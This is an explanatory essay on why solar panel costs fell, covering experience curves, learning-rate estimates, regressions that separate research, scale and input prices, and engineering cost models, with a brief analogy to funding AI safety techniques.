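# Why solar panels became cheap, and what the causes imply for AI safety spending

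## Solar panel costs and the experience curve

A solar panel, or photovoltaic module, converts sunlight into electricity. In the early 1970s the US space programme was nearly the only customer that could afford one, according to *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (Nemet, 2005). By the end of 2025 the world had installed about 2.95 terawatts (million megawatts) of panels, according to *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026), a survey from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Nemet put the world's total generating capacity in 2004 at roughly 4 terawatts.

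Solar panels became more than 90% cheaper. Analysts usually summarise this fall with an experience curve, which relates the cost of a panel to the total number of panels ever made. The curve fits the historical data well, but several different processes could have produced it.

### From polysilicon to module

Glenk, Meier and Reichelstein (2021), in *Cost Dynamics of Clean Energy Technologies*, divide the manufacture of a module into five steps:

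1. Producers purify crude silicon into polysilicon, which remains the most expensive material in the cell.
2. They melt the polysilicon and grow it into solid blocks called ingots.
3. They saw the ingots into thin slices called wafers.
4. They turn each wafer into a cell by treating and coating its surfaces and adding metal contacts, mostly silver and aluminium paste, that carry the current away.
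5. They wire the cells together, seal them behind glass, and add a frame and a junction box. The result is a module.

Panels differ in size and quality, so the industry compares their cost per watt of power output. It measures output in watts of direct current under standard test conditions, which include sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre. A panel's rating in watts is therefore its area in square metres times 1,000 times its efficiency, the share of sunlight it converts to electricity. The International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics (ITRPV 2026), prepared by 38 manufacturers, suppliers, institutes and consultants, assumes that an average panel in 2025 had an area of 2 square metres and a rating of 462 watts, which implies an efficiency of about 23%.

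More efficient cells can lower the cost per watt even if the factory spends as much on each panel as before. At 9 cents a watt, the average price at the end of 2025, that panel sells for about $42. A panel of the same size with the 8% efficiency typical of 1980 would produce 160 watts, so the same $42 would come to 26 cents a watt.

Cost per watt doesn't account for how long a panel lasts or how reliably it works, which is one of Nemet's criticisms of curves drawn in dollars per watt. The measure also covers only the panel. In ITRPV's survey, a large solar plant in Europe or Asia costs 50 to 56 cents a watt. Panels now make up less than a fifth of that cost, and the rest goes on supports, wiring, inverters, labour and development.

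### Cost and price since 1980

The most careful long series of manufacturing costs comes from *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). It collected estimates of what a typical crystalline silicon module cost to make worldwide, which in 2015 dollars were $29.07 a watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

That is a 27-fold fall in 32 years. Almost $25 of the $28 reduction came before 2001, but the cost fell faster in percentage terms afterward, by about 11% a year compared with about 9% before. The experience curve describes cost declines in percentages.

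Cost here means what a manufacturer spends on silicon, other materials, wages, electricity and equipment, while price is what a buyer pays. Kavlak and colleagues chose cost because technical improvement affects it directly, whereas price also includes a mark-up that varies with competition. But manufacturers rarely publish their costs, so most long-running data series, including the one Nemet used, record prices as a stand-in.

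Price can be a poor stand-in for cost. Polysilicon ran short in the mid-2000s and module prices rose for a time, even though manufacturers had not become worse at making panels. Then Chinese manufacturers expanded capacity rapidly during the financial crisis, and prices fell. Glenk and colleagues report an analysis of the accounts of about a dozen module makers for 2008 to 2013, which compared prices with the full long-run cost of a module, including a return on the capital invested. Prices were below that cost except for a short period between late 2009 and early 2011.

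The industry is in a similar position now. ITRPV puts the average spot price at the end of 2025 at $0.09 a watt in 2025 dollars, about a cent higher than a year earlier. Factories had the capacity to assemble about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year but shipped 706. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) attributes the steep price falls of 2023 and 2024 to this overcapacity and the resulting competition, and the small recovery in 2025 to Chinese reforms that froze new expansion. In October 2026, SMM's *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (2026) described Chinese module prices as already close to most producers' cash cost, which is roughly what a factory spends to keep running, excluding the cost of its buildings and machines. A month later, pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026)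 put the benchmark export price for mainstream Chinese modules at $0.106 a watt.

Module prices also vary by country. The median price of a module assembled in the United States was $0.30 a watt in July 2026 (Casey 2026, *‘Wait-and-see’ approach driving stability in US module prices, according to Anza*), about three times the Chinese export price that year.

The $1.08 figure for 2012 is a manufacturing cost in 2015 dollars, while the $0.09 figure for 2025 is a spot price during a glut, in 2025 dollars. Panels have certainly become much cheaper to make since 2012, but comparing these figures doesn't show that the cost fell twelvefold.

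### The experience curve

In 1936, before there was a solar industry, T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft frame fell steadily with the number of frames already built. Nemet distinguishes this original *learning curve*, which describes workers' productivity inside one plant, from the later *experience curve*, which applies the same formula to all manufacturing costs across an entire industry. Solar studies nearly always use the experience curve but often call it a learning curve.

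The formula is

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the cost per watt once the industry has produced a cumulative total of $X$ watts, $C_0$ is the cost at some starting total $X_0$, and $b$ is a positive constant that sets how steeply cost falls. If cumulative output doubles, $X/X_0$ equals 2 and cost falls to $2^{-b}$ of what it was. The percentage saved is the learning rate:

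$$\text{learning rate} = 1 - 2^{-b}$$

With $b = 0.322$, $2^{-b}$ is 0.80 and the learning rate is 20%. The same percentage applies to every doubling, whether from one megawatt to two or from one terawatt to two. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the relation is a straight line of slope $-b$. Researchers usually estimate $b$ by fitting this line to historical data.

At a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of cumulative output leaves 80% of the previous cost, so ten doublings leave $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the starting cost. A panel that began at $10 a watt would end at about $1.07. Ten doublings are a 1,024-fold increase in cumulative output, which is much easier for a new industry to achieve than a mature one. ITRPV counts 3,178 gigawatts of modules shipped up to the end of 2025. At 2025's pace of 706 gigawatts a year, the next doubling would take four and a half years.

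Cumulative output is slightly uncertain. ITRPV's figure for modules installed is 2,844 gigawatts, which is lower than its figure for modules shipped because some panels are in warehouses or in transit and others replace old ones. Jäger-Waldau's figure is over 100 gigawatts higher than ITRPV's installed figure, and he warns that some countries report the capacity of the grid connection, which can be as little as half that of the panels behind it. These gaps barely matter on a logarithmic scale, where the difference between ITRPV's two totals is about a sixth of one doubling.

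The choice of years matters far more. The usual figure for solar modules is about 20% per doubling, which Kavlak and colleagues cite for the period since the 1970s. More recent estimates are higher:

| Source | Years | Learning rate for price |
|---|---|---|
| Glenk and colleagues | 1976–2008 | 20.8% |
| Glenk and colleagues | 2008–2019 | 38.8% |
| ITRPV | 1976–2025 | 26.0% |
| ITRPV | 2006–2025 | 40.8% |

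ITRPV's 26.0% is the most recent estimate for the whole record, up from 25.8% a year earlier and 24.9% the year before that.

Part of the jump after 2006 or 2008 probably reflects market conditions. Both periods start around a polysilicon shortage, when prices were high, and ITRPV's ends in a glut. A line from a price peak to a trough is steeper than the underlying trend. But falling margins cannot explain the whole jump, because the same study of company accounts for 2008 to 2013 found that core manufacturing costs (materials, labour and overhead) also fell by about 38% per doubling.

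Installed capacity grew from 4 megawatts in 1976 to 627,000 megawatts in 2019, or about 17 doublings, according to the figures that Glenk and colleagues use. If the price had fallen 20% with each doubling from its 1976 level of $81.62 a watt, it would have been roughly $1.74 in 2019. Because the curve steepened, the actual average price was $0.26.

### How far a forecast can drift

Climate and energy models use the curve to project future costs, and Nemet tested how much the projections depend on the data used. He compared the two most comprehensive world surveys of module prices then available, one by Paul Maycock and one by the firm Strategies Unlimited. Over the same period, Maycock's prices gave a learning rate of 26%, and those of Strategies Unlimited gave 17%.

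Nemet then calculated when each curve would reach $0.30 a watt if the industry grew by 15% a year. That was a mid-range estimate of the price at which solar would compete with conventional power. The 26% curve would reach it in 2039 and the 17% curve in 2067.

A nine-point difference in the learning rate becomes a 28-year difference in the forecast because the error compounds with every doubling. Reaching the target from about $3 a watt, roughly the price in the early 2000s, requires a tenfold fall. That takes between seven and eight doublings at a 26% learning rate and more than twelve at 17%. At 15% growth each doubling takes about five years, so the extra doublings add more than two decades. Nemet points out that analysts regard an $R^2$ above 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit) as strong support for a curve, but that the remaining scatter can still shift a forecast by decades. His two surveys differed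 mostly in their prices for the 1970s, so a disagreement about a few tiny early markets changed the forecast for the middle of the 21st century.

Both dates were far too late. The average price was already below $0.30 in 2019. The industry had also grown much faster than 15% a year. Jäger-Waldau gives 29.6% a year for production between 2014 and 2025, and Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* gives about 27% a year for cumulative installations between 2014 and 2024. Faster growth made each doubling come sooner, and after 2008 each doubling also cut the price by more than either survey implied. Projections made in the 1970s, by contrast, greatly overestimated progress because the curve flattened around 1980. The formula gives no way to predict when the curve will bend.

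### Four drivers behind one curve

Engineers can trace the fall in cost to changes in the product, such as thinner wafers and more efficient cells. Four broader processes behind those changes recur throughout the literature. The definitions below largely follow Kavlak and colleagues.

*Research* covers improvements that need a laboratory or some non-routine activity in the factory, such as an experimental production line. For example, development work on wire saws allowed factories to cut thinner wafers and turn less of each ingot into dust, so each wafer needed less polysilicon. The typical wafer was 500 micrometres thick in 1980 and 180 in 2012.

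*Economies of scale* are savings from larger plants, bulk purchases, or larger suppliers. A typical module factory made about 1 megawatt of panels a year in 1980 and about 1,000 megawatts in 2012. The larger plant spreads the cost of its infrastructure over many more panels and needs less labour for each one. These savings don't depend on past experience, so a newcomer with enough capital and customers could build the big factory from the start.

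*Learning-by-doing* means small improvements that come from repeating routine production. The most likely example is yield, the share of wafers, cells and modules that are usable, which rose from 75% in 1980 to 95% in 2012. As production went on, factories got better at quality control and broke fewer wafers in handling. Many people use "learning" for the whole fall along the experience curve, which suggests that practice caused all of it. The learning rate is only the measured percentage fall, whatever its causes.

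A *spillover* is a gain one firm or industry gets from work another paid for. For decades, solar factories made panels largely from silicon wafers that computer-chip makers had rejected as too impure. The chip industry had paid to develop and build the plants that purified polysilicon, and it used more than 80% of the world's supply before 2000.

The four categories overlap. Automation raised yields, for example, but designing the machines took research. Larger plants also tend to have better yields, so the same improvement can look like a result of both learning-by-doing and scale. Kavlak and colleagues class yield under learning-by-doing but allow that research may have played a part. They class wafer size under research but allow that learning-by-doing may have played a part.

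The experience curve includes none of these distinctions. Its only explanatory variable is cumulative output, which can never go down. As output rose over the decades, factories were also growing, laboratories were accumulating results and chip makers were improving their silicon, so the curve attributes their combined effect to cumulative output. A good fit therefore cannot show whether output itself caused any of the fall in costs. Nemet adds that reading the curve as literal learning-by-doing across an industry requires assuming that every firm benefits fully from the experience of all the others.

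A forecaster may be able to tolerate this, provided the processes keep moving together. It is a more serious problem for a government that must divide a fixed budget between funding research and subsidizing sales, for example by guaranteeing a high price for solar electricity. Suppose the curve shows a 20% learning rate and a subsidy is large enough to double cumulative output. If the whole slope comes from processes driven by sales, the subsidy lowers cost by 20%. If half of the slope comes from advances in public laboratories and other industries that would have happened anyway, the extra sales lower cost by only about 11%, and some of the money might have lowered cost more if spent on research. The historical curve is the same in both cases. A growing market also encourages firms to do their own research, so some of the cost reduction that appears to come from research is partly due to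 sales.

The same choice arises for AI safety techniques, which make an AI system less likely to cause harm. Examples include training a model on people's judgements of its answers and filtering its output. These techniques take computing power and labour, and sometimes make the system less useful. A company or funder that wants to reduce these burdens can pay for research or promote wider use, hoping that practice and scale will reduce them. The better option depends on how much each driver contributes, which cannot be inferred from a record of shrinking burdens, just as it cannot be inferred from the falling cost of solar panels.

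## Statistical studies that add research, prices and time

If a curve has only one variable, the whole fall in price gets attributed to it, so economists usually add other variables and estimate their effects together. For solar panels, they have tried time, research spending, factory size and the price of silicon. Their estimates differ widely, largely because nearly everything that could have made panels cheaper was growing at the same time.

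### Telling output apart from time

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, set out the problem algebraically. Suppose an industry's output has grown at a steady rate $g$ for a long time, so that its cumulative output also grows at $g$. Experience lowers cost with an exponent $b$, as in the experience curve, which takes $bg$ off the cost each year. Everything else lowers cost at a rate $h$. Nordhaus counts research, economies of scale, spillovers and new inventions under $h$. A researcher who fits the ordinary experience curve to this industry in effect divides the whole yearly fall in cost by the growth of cumulative output, and gets

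$$\beta = \frac{bg + h}{g} = b + \frac{h}{g}$$

The measured exponent $\beta$ equals the true exponent $b$ only if $h$ is zero.

Suppose an industry's output grows by 30% a year, about the recent pace of solar. Its cost falls by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to its output, and the true exponent is 0.1, so experience lowers cost by another 3% a year. The total fall is 8% a year, which gives a measured exponent of 8/30, or 0.267. That corresponds to a learning rate of about 17%, when the true one is about 7%.

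It might seem that a regression with both time and cumulative output in it would sort this out. With perfectly steady growth it can't, because the logarithm of cumulative output then rises in a straight line with time, and the two variables carry the same information. All of the following combinations would fit the example industry equally well:

| Exponent on output | Learning rate | Yearly fall in cost from other causes | Total yearly fall |
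|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.267 | 17% | 0% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 24% | −4% (other causes raise cost) | 8% |

A government that paid for one extra doubling of output would get a saving of between 0% and 24%, depending on which row is correct.

Nordhaus then lets causation run the other way as well, since cheaper products sell more. Let sales grow at a rate $z$ for reasons other than price, and let each 1% fall in price raise sales by $\varepsilon$ per cent. If price falls at the same rate as cost, the measured exponent becomes

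$$\beta = \frac{h + bz}{z + \varepsilon h}$$

In his example, the price response $\varepsilon$ is 1, sales would grow by 4% a year at a constant price, and cost falls by 1% a year for reasons other than experience. If experience has no effect, the measured exponent is still 0.2, a learning rate of about 13%. If the true exponent $b$ is 0.25, the measured one is 0.4. The measured exponent is too high whenever $\varepsilon b$ is less than 1, which for a true exponent of 0.25 means any price response below 4.

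Nordhaus also ran the regressions on real data, for productivity in the US nonfarm business sector between 1948 and 2007. The regression on time alone gives growth of about 1.05% a year. The regression on cumulative output alone gives a learning exponent of 0.278, which is unremarkable. With both variables included, the exponent rises to 2.15. That would mean costs fall by more than three quarters with every doubling of cumulative output, which can fit the record only if other causes were pushing productivity steeply down for sixty years. The errors also persist from year to year. In the regression on output alone, the correlation between one year's error and the next year's is 0.89, so the sixty annual observations contain far fewer than sixty independent pieces of evidence.

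Nordhaus repeated the exercise for 34 industries. Only four had a learning exponent between 0 and 0.5, the range he considers plausible. Adding a time trend changed the estimates so much that the new ones had a correlation of 0.009 with the old. He was chiefly worried about energy models that choose technologies by projected cost, because they will favor a technology whose learning exponent is inflated.

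These are broad industries, some of which grow slowly, and the bias $h/g$ is largest when growth is slow. Solar output has grown much faster than the US economy, so a given amount of outside progress distorts its curve less. But outside progress in solar was unusually large, given how much the industry took from chip makers.

### Forecasting contests

Another way to compare time with output is to see which predicts costs better. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and output data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used a method called hindcasting. For each technology, they fitted a formula to the data up to a past year, forecast the later costs and measured the error, then moved forward a year and repeated the process.

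They tested six formulas. In the experience curve, cost depends on cumulative output, and a variant uses the previous year's cumulative output. In a generalised form of Moore's law, which originally described the regular improvement of computer chips, cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of output. A formula based only on annual output represents economies of scale alone. One of the remaining two combines cumulative output with annual output, and the other combines it with time.

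The experience curve gave the best forecasts, and the time trend came close behind. The time trend did somewhat worse than the experience curve at long horizons, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Annual output did worse at short horizons. These gaps were small, since forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The formula that combined cumulative output with time, the regression Nordhaus warned about, fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison.

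The explanation for the near-tie comes from the technology forecaster Devendra Sahal. If cost falls and cumulative output rises by steady percentages each year, the two will follow an experience curve even if neither causes the other, and dividing one rate by the other gives the curve's exponent. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The exponents they calculated from each technology's two rates closely matched those they got by fitting experience curves.

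Because cumulative output did better than annual output at short horizons, they suggest that learning plays a part in addition to economies of scale. That is possible, but cumulative output never falls, so it would also reflect accumulated research or a better supply chain. Their data were a weak test of annual output in any case, because the output of these technologies rarely dropped much.

The comparison also favours output by using information a real forecaster would not have. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar exercise on 51 products, in which the output-based forecasts use the cumulative output that actually occurred later. A forecaster in 1990 did not know how many panels the world would make by 2000. And if panels unexpectedly became cheap and sales rose in response, the later sales figures would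 give some information about the later cost.

Lafond and colleagues worked out how accurate an output-based forecast should be if the experience curve is true. The expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

$$\sigma^2\left(T + \frac{T^2}{n}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{s^2 + r_p^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the yearly surprises in cost, $T$ is the number of years ahead, $n$ is the number of past yearly changes used to fit the curve, $r_p$ and $r_f$ are the average growth rates of cumulative output in the past and the future, and $s^2$ is the variance of the past growth rate. The first term is bad luck that accumulates. The second comes from having estimated the exponent imperfectly. If output grows steadily, $s$ is zero and the two growth rates are equal, so the bracket shrinks to $T + T^2/n$. That is exactly the expression for a forecast from time alone.

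Uneven growth is therefore useful because it shows how cost changes when output speeds up or slows down. For a ten-year forecast from ten years of data, the bracket equals 20 if growth was steady. If growth had varied around its average by as much as the average itself, the bracket would be 15. But the growth of cumulative output rarely varies that much. In an industry that has long grown at 30% a year, the latest year's output is about 23% of the cumulative total. If sales suddenly halved, the total would still grow by nearly 12% the next year.

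Other studies have found results on both sides of this near-tie. Lafond and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Alberth in which the experience curve was vastly better than a time trend, and work by Magee and others in which costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast the costs of 53 technologies from time alone and found that they could predict how large the errors would be. Researchers still fit one-variable curves. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 analysis of space launch, reports that the cost per kilogram has fallen by 0.34% for each 1% increase in cumulative payload, about 21% per doubling, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 since the turn of the century. Given Sahal's argument, one would expect a fit like that for any technology whose cost and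 output both change at steady rates.

Lafond and colleagues regard time as just as good as output for predicting what happens if current trends continue, and more convenient. Output is more useful for judging a policy, provided that increasing it causes costs to fall. Their method assumes this without testing it.

### Adding a stock of research

Research spending gives a regression more to work with than time does, because budgets go down as well as up. Kobos, Erickson and Drennen (2006), in *Technological learning and renewable energy costs*, describe dramatic declines in US government spending on energy research during the 1980s, while solar shipments continued to grow. The standard way to use this variation is the two-factor curve:

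$$C = C_0 X^{-a} K^{-b}$$

$X$ is cumulative output, as before, and $K$ is the knowledge stock, which is accumulated research spending. The exponent on output is $a$, and $b$ now measures the effect of research.

Money spent on research this year does not make this year's panels cheaper, and much of what laboratories learned about the cells of 1975 is of no use for the cells of 2000. Researchers therefore build the stock with a delay and let it decay:

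$$K_{t+1} = (1-\rho)K_t + R_{t-s}$$

$R$ is yearly research spending, $s$ is the lag in years, and $\rho$ is the share of the stock that becomes obsolete each year. With $\rho$ at 10%, about 35% of any year's contribution is left after a decade.

The two-factor curve gives the percentage saved by doubling cumulative output with the knowledge stock held constant, $1 - 2^{-a}$, and the percentage saved by doubling the knowledge stock with cumulative output held constant, $1 - 2^{-b}$. Researchers call these learning by doing and learning by searching, but "output rate" and "research rate" are safer names because cumulative output still reflects much more than practice.

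Kobos and colleagues estimated both rates for solar modules, using world data for 1975 to 2000. They derived costs from Paul Maycock's module prices by assuming a constant profit margin, and measured research using official statistics on government spending. Assuming a three-year lag and 10% yearly depreciation for research, they found an output rate of 18.4% and a research rate of 14.3%. On this estimate, doubling both cumulative output and the stock of research would cut the cost by about 30%.

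They then varied the two assumptions. A selection of the 13 settings they tried:

| Lag | Yearly depreciation | Output rate | Research rate | Variance inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.1% | 25.9% | 9.4 |
| 3 years | 0% | 13.1% | 18.2% | 21.5 |
| 3 years | 5% | 16.3% | 16.0% | 13.2 |
| 3 years | 10% | 18.4% | 14.3% | 9.1 |
| 4 years | 10% | 17.0% | 12.9% | 10.9 |
| 5 years | 10% | −16.3% | 4.5% | 11.5 |

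The variance inflation factor measures collinearity, the tendency of explanatory variables to move together. A factor of 9 means that the variance of each estimated exponent is nine times what it would be if output and research were unrelated. Kobos and colleagues required a factor of no more than 10, errors that were not correlated from year to year, and exponents that were both statistically distinguishable from zero. Their preferred setting is the only one of the 13 that passes every test, with a factor of 9.1. The same depreciation with a four-year lag fails because its factor is 10.9.

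Among the estimates that use a three-year lag, collinearity falls as the assumed depreciation rate rises. A research stock that never depreciates can only grow, like cumulative output, whereas one that loses a tenth of its value each year levels off when budgets shrink. The preferred estimate therefore depends on the assumption that makes research least similar to output. Kobos and colleagues had precedent for this assumption, since earlier researchers had also used three years and 10%, but the solar data alone can't confirm it.

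With a five-year lag, the regression implies that each doubling of output made panels 16% more expensive, which is implausible. But that version explains 99.1% of the variation in the data and the preferred version explains 99.0%, so fit is not a useful way to choose between them.

Kobos and colleagues list other researchers' estimates for solar panels, with output rates between 16.6% and 25% and research rates between 9% and 36%. Both ends of the research range come from Criqui and colleagues, who give one pair of estimates with 16.6% for output and 36% for research, and another with 25% and 9%. A regression that cannot separate the effects of two variables produces results like these, because a higher estimate for one comes with a lower estimate for the other.

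The percentages also do not show where to spend the next dollar, because doubling a knowledge stock costs a different amount from doubling the number of panels ever made, and both costs change as the totals grow.

Jamasb (2007), *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves*, is sometimes cited alongside these solar estimates, but it covers solar thermal plants, which use the sun's heat to drive a generator and contain no photovoltaic cells. For 1985 to 2001, Jamasb found an output rate of 2.2% and a research rate of 5.3%. When he left research out, the output rate was 22.5%. The one-variable rate therefore included cost reductions that output didn't cause, although the estimate rests on 17 years of data from an industry whose installed capacity averaged 256 megawatts.

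The result doesn't apply to panels. In Kobos and colleagues' preferred estimate, the output rate for modules is still 18.4% with research included, not far below the usual 20%. The result may reflect the early state of solar thermal power, which had barely begun to spread, more than the effect of research in general. Across the dozen electricity technologies in Jamasb's study, which include coal, nuclear and wind, research rates were generally higher than output rates, and every output rate was higher when the curve left out research.

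Jamasb made the most direct attempt among these studies to deal with reverse causation, in which low cost raises sales. He estimated the cost equation jointly with a second equation, in which installed capacity depends on cost. For onshore wind from 1980 to 1998, each 1% fall in cost went with about 3.5% more installed capacity, which suggests that much of the usual link between wind capacity and cost could come from lower costs raising capacity. The figure is probably too high, because the wind equation has no time trend and so counts the effects of subsidies and everything else that favoured wind power as effects of cheaper turbines. For solar thermal power the paired equations gave no acceptable result, so Jamasb used the cost equation alone.

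Similar fallbacks are common in the two-factor literature. Jamasb dropped the time variable wherever it was insignificant or had the wrong sign, and used a simpler model wherever the fuller one gave implausible exponents. He discloses these choices and warns that regressions on short, strongly trending series can be spurious. But if researchers discard results that contradict the theory, the published estimates will support it more strongly than the data do.

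Missing data on company research bias the solar estimates in a more predictable direction. Kobos and colleagues note that industry figures are especially scarce, and their own knowledge stock counts government spending. Companies tend to spend more on research as their sales grow. If that spending lowers cost but is missing from $K$, the regression attributes its effect to $X$, and the estimated output rate is too high.

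Rubin, Azevedo and colleagues (2015) report in *A review of learning rates for electricity supply technologies* that the one-variable curve is still the most common form, both in research and in the large energy models used for planning. Azevedo, Jaramillo and colleagues compare published learning rates in a related conference abstract, *Modeling Technology Learning for Electricity Supply Technologies*. The rates for fossil-fuel plants are small and fairly similar, while the rates for wind, solar and biomass power vary widely, with upper values of 45% to 53%. Even allowing for differences in place and period, a modeller can justify nearly any future for renewable power by choosing a rate from that literature.

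### Input prices

Yu, van Sark and Alsema (2011), in *Unraveling the photovoltaic technology learning curve by incorporation of input price changes*, set out to explain why module prices did not fall in some periods when cumulative capacity rose. Read literally, the experience curve would mean that technical progress had stopped in those periods.

A rise in the price of an input, as in the polysilicon shortage, can produce the same pattern. Suppose a doubling of output cuts the cost of a panel by 20%, and over the same years silicon, which makes up a quarter of that cost, doubles in price. The doubled silicon price raises the cost by 25%, and 0.80 times 1.25 is 1, so the panel costs what it did before. The improvement then appears all at once when silicon becomes cheap again. Yu and colleagues built a curve with separate terms for input prices and scale, and concluded that both belong in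 it and that learning had continued while panel prices were flat.

Pillai (2015), in *Drivers of cost reduction in solar photovoltaics*, improved on earlier studies by using data on individual companies. The data gave reported costs, where most earlier studies used prices, and let him compare companies with one another as well as with their own past. The sample covers 15 large makers of silicon panels between 2005 and 2012. They accounted for 13% of world production in 2005 and 38% in 2012, and Chinese firms' share of the panels in the sample rose from 32% to 82%.

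Cost here is the cost of goods sold in each company's annual accounts (materials, direct labour, utilities and depreciation of equipment) divided by the watts it shipped. It leaves out research, marketing and administration. In 2011 dollars, the average rose from $3.30 a watt in 2005 to $3.70 in 2007, then fell to $0.90 in 2012. Prices fell faster than costs after 2010, so the industry's average gross margin, which had been around 20%, dropped to 11% in 2011 and 2% in 2012.

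Pillai derived his regression from a simple model of a factory. A firm makes panel area, which efficiency converts into watts, out of equipment and silicon, and can substitute one for the other to some degree, since better machines waste less silicon. Experience may raise the area it gets from given inputs. The firm takes the price of silicon and the cost of equipment as given and chooses the cheapest mix. Working through that choice and taking logarithms yields

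$$\ln c = \beta_0 + \beta_t t + \beta_E \ln E + \beta_y \ln y + \beta_X \ln X + \beta_u \ln u + \beta_v \ln v + \beta_I \ln I$$

where $c$ is a firm's cost per watt, $t$ the year, $E$ its panels' efficiency, $y$ its current output, $X$ cumulative output, $u$ the grams of silicon it uses per watt, $v$ the price of polysilicon and $I$ the capital spending of all the firms together.

The equation includes industry-wide capital spending because firms paid less per unit of production capacity in years when they bought more of it. Total spending rose with the 0.73 power of the capacity they bought, so a doubling of purchases went with a price per unit about 17% lower. Pillai suggests that the reason is economies of scale among the companies that make the production equipment.

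He began with one variable at a time:

| Variable in the regression | Fall in cost | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 21% a year | 0.71 |
| Cumulative industry output | 19% per doubling | 0.65 |
| Average plant size | 22% per doubling | 0.64 |

Any one of these rows, taken alone, could support a plausible explanation of why panels became cheap, whether time, experience or economies of scale. When the regression includes all the variables, $R^2$ rises to 0.93, but none of these three is statistically significant. The exponent on plant size is close to zero. The exponent on cumulative output has the wrong sign, so that more experience goes with higher cost, though the margin of error is wide. Using each firm's own cumulative output instead of the industry's gave similar results.

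Four variables and one difference between countries remained significant. A 1% fall in the polysilicon price was associated with a 0.9% fall in cost, a 1% cut in silicon use with a 0.5% fall, a 1% gain in efficiency with a fall of nearly 1%, and a 1% rise in industry investment with a 0.26% fall. Chinese firms' costs were about 22% lower than those of other firms with the same efficiency and silicon use. Pillai cites an engineering study that attributes this gap to provincial subsidies for land, factory space and electricity, and to a dense network of suppliers.

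Multiplying each exponent by the yearly change in its variable gives a decomposition. For example, average silicon use fell from 9.1 grams a watt in 2006 to 5.2 in 2012, about 9% a year, and 9% times 0.52 is close to 5 points. Of an average cost decline of 20.9% a year, the amounts are:

| Factor | Points of the yearly fall |
|---|---|
| Lower polysilicon price | 7.0 |
| Higher industry investment | 5.3 |
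| Less silicon per watt | 5.0 |
| Higher cell and module efficiency | 2.1 |
| Residual | 1.5 |

The table has no row for the Chinese cost advantage. If firms with costs 22% lower grow from 32% to 82% of production over seven years, that shift alone lowers average cost by somewhat under 2% a year, which is about the size of the residual.

Pillai concludes that governments seeking cheaper panels should support technical progress at the suppliers of silicon and machinery as well as at the panel makers. The finding about suppliers is plausible and fits the history of the silicon shortage. The finding that plant size mattered little in this period is also fairly strong, because plant size differs between firms and the regression estimates its effect precisely. Even at the edge of the margin of error, doubling a plant's size saved only about 5%. This is compatible with Nemet's finding that plant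 size was important between 1975 and 2001, because plants were much smaller then and, as Pillai notes, the benefits of enlarging them were probably much greater.

The finding against experience is weaker than it looks. Cumulative industry output, the polysilicon price, industry investment and the year itself each have one value a year for all firms, so the regression must separate four trends with eight annual values. The margin of error on cumulative output is wide enough to include a learning rate of about 10%. The polysilicon figure is also questionable. Pillai's model multiplies the price of silicon by the grams used per watt, so the two should have equal exponents, but he estimates 0.91 for price and 0.52 for use. An exponent of 0.91 would also mean that silicon made up about nine tenths of the cost of a panel, leaving little for glass, silver, labour and machinery. The estimate for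 price probably includes the effect of other things that became cheaper in the same years, and if so, the 7.0 points credited to polysilicon overstate its contribution.

The regression also has a problem that more data would not fix. It holds efficiency and silicon use constant, so it tests only whether experience lowers cost in ways that affect neither. If workers learned over the years to break fewer wafers, each watt would need less silicon, and Pillai's decomposition would attribute the saving to silicon use rather than to experience.

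## Engineering cost models of the panel and the factory

An analyst can work out some causes of cheaper panels without running a regression. For example, doubling a panel's efficiency halves its cost per watt if nothing else changes. An engineering cost model combines many relations of this kind. The analyst lists the features of the panel and the factory that changed, writes down how each one affects the cost, and calculates how much each change saved.

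The main difficulty with the regressions is that efficiency and plant size rose over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. An engineering cost model can calculate the effect of efficiency from the definition of cost per watt, regardless of plant size. The effect of plant size doesn't follow from a definition, so the modeller has to assume it, and in two careful models larger plants account for 43% and 8% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001.

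### Seven factors, one year at a time

The higher figure comes from *Beyond the learning curve* (Nemet 2006), the journal version of the 2005 paper that compared two surveys of module prices. Nemet chose seven factors: module efficiency, plant size, the price of polysilicon, grams of silicon per watt, yield, wafer size, and the share of panels made from polycrystalline silicon, which consists of many small crystals and is cheaper than one large crystal. He collected data on each factor from 1975 to 2001 and filled the gaps by assuming constant growth between the years with data. For each factor, he then calculated how much the cost would have changed from one year to the next if only that factor had changed.

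For efficiency, $\eta$, the calculation is

$$\Delta C_t = C_{t-1}\left(\frac{\eta_{t-1}}{\eta_t}-1\right)$$

If a panel costs $10 a watt and efficiency rises from 10% to 10.5%, the saving is 48 cents. For plant size, $S$, it is

$$\Delta C_t = C_{t-1}\left[\left(\frac{S_t}{S_{t-1}}\right)^{-0.18}-1\right]$$

so a plant 20% larger takes 32 cents off the same panel. The exponent 0.18 means that doubling a plant lowers the cost of everything it makes by about 12%. Nemet borrowed it from a study of operating costs in the semiconductor industry, whose production processes he judged the most similar to those of solar.

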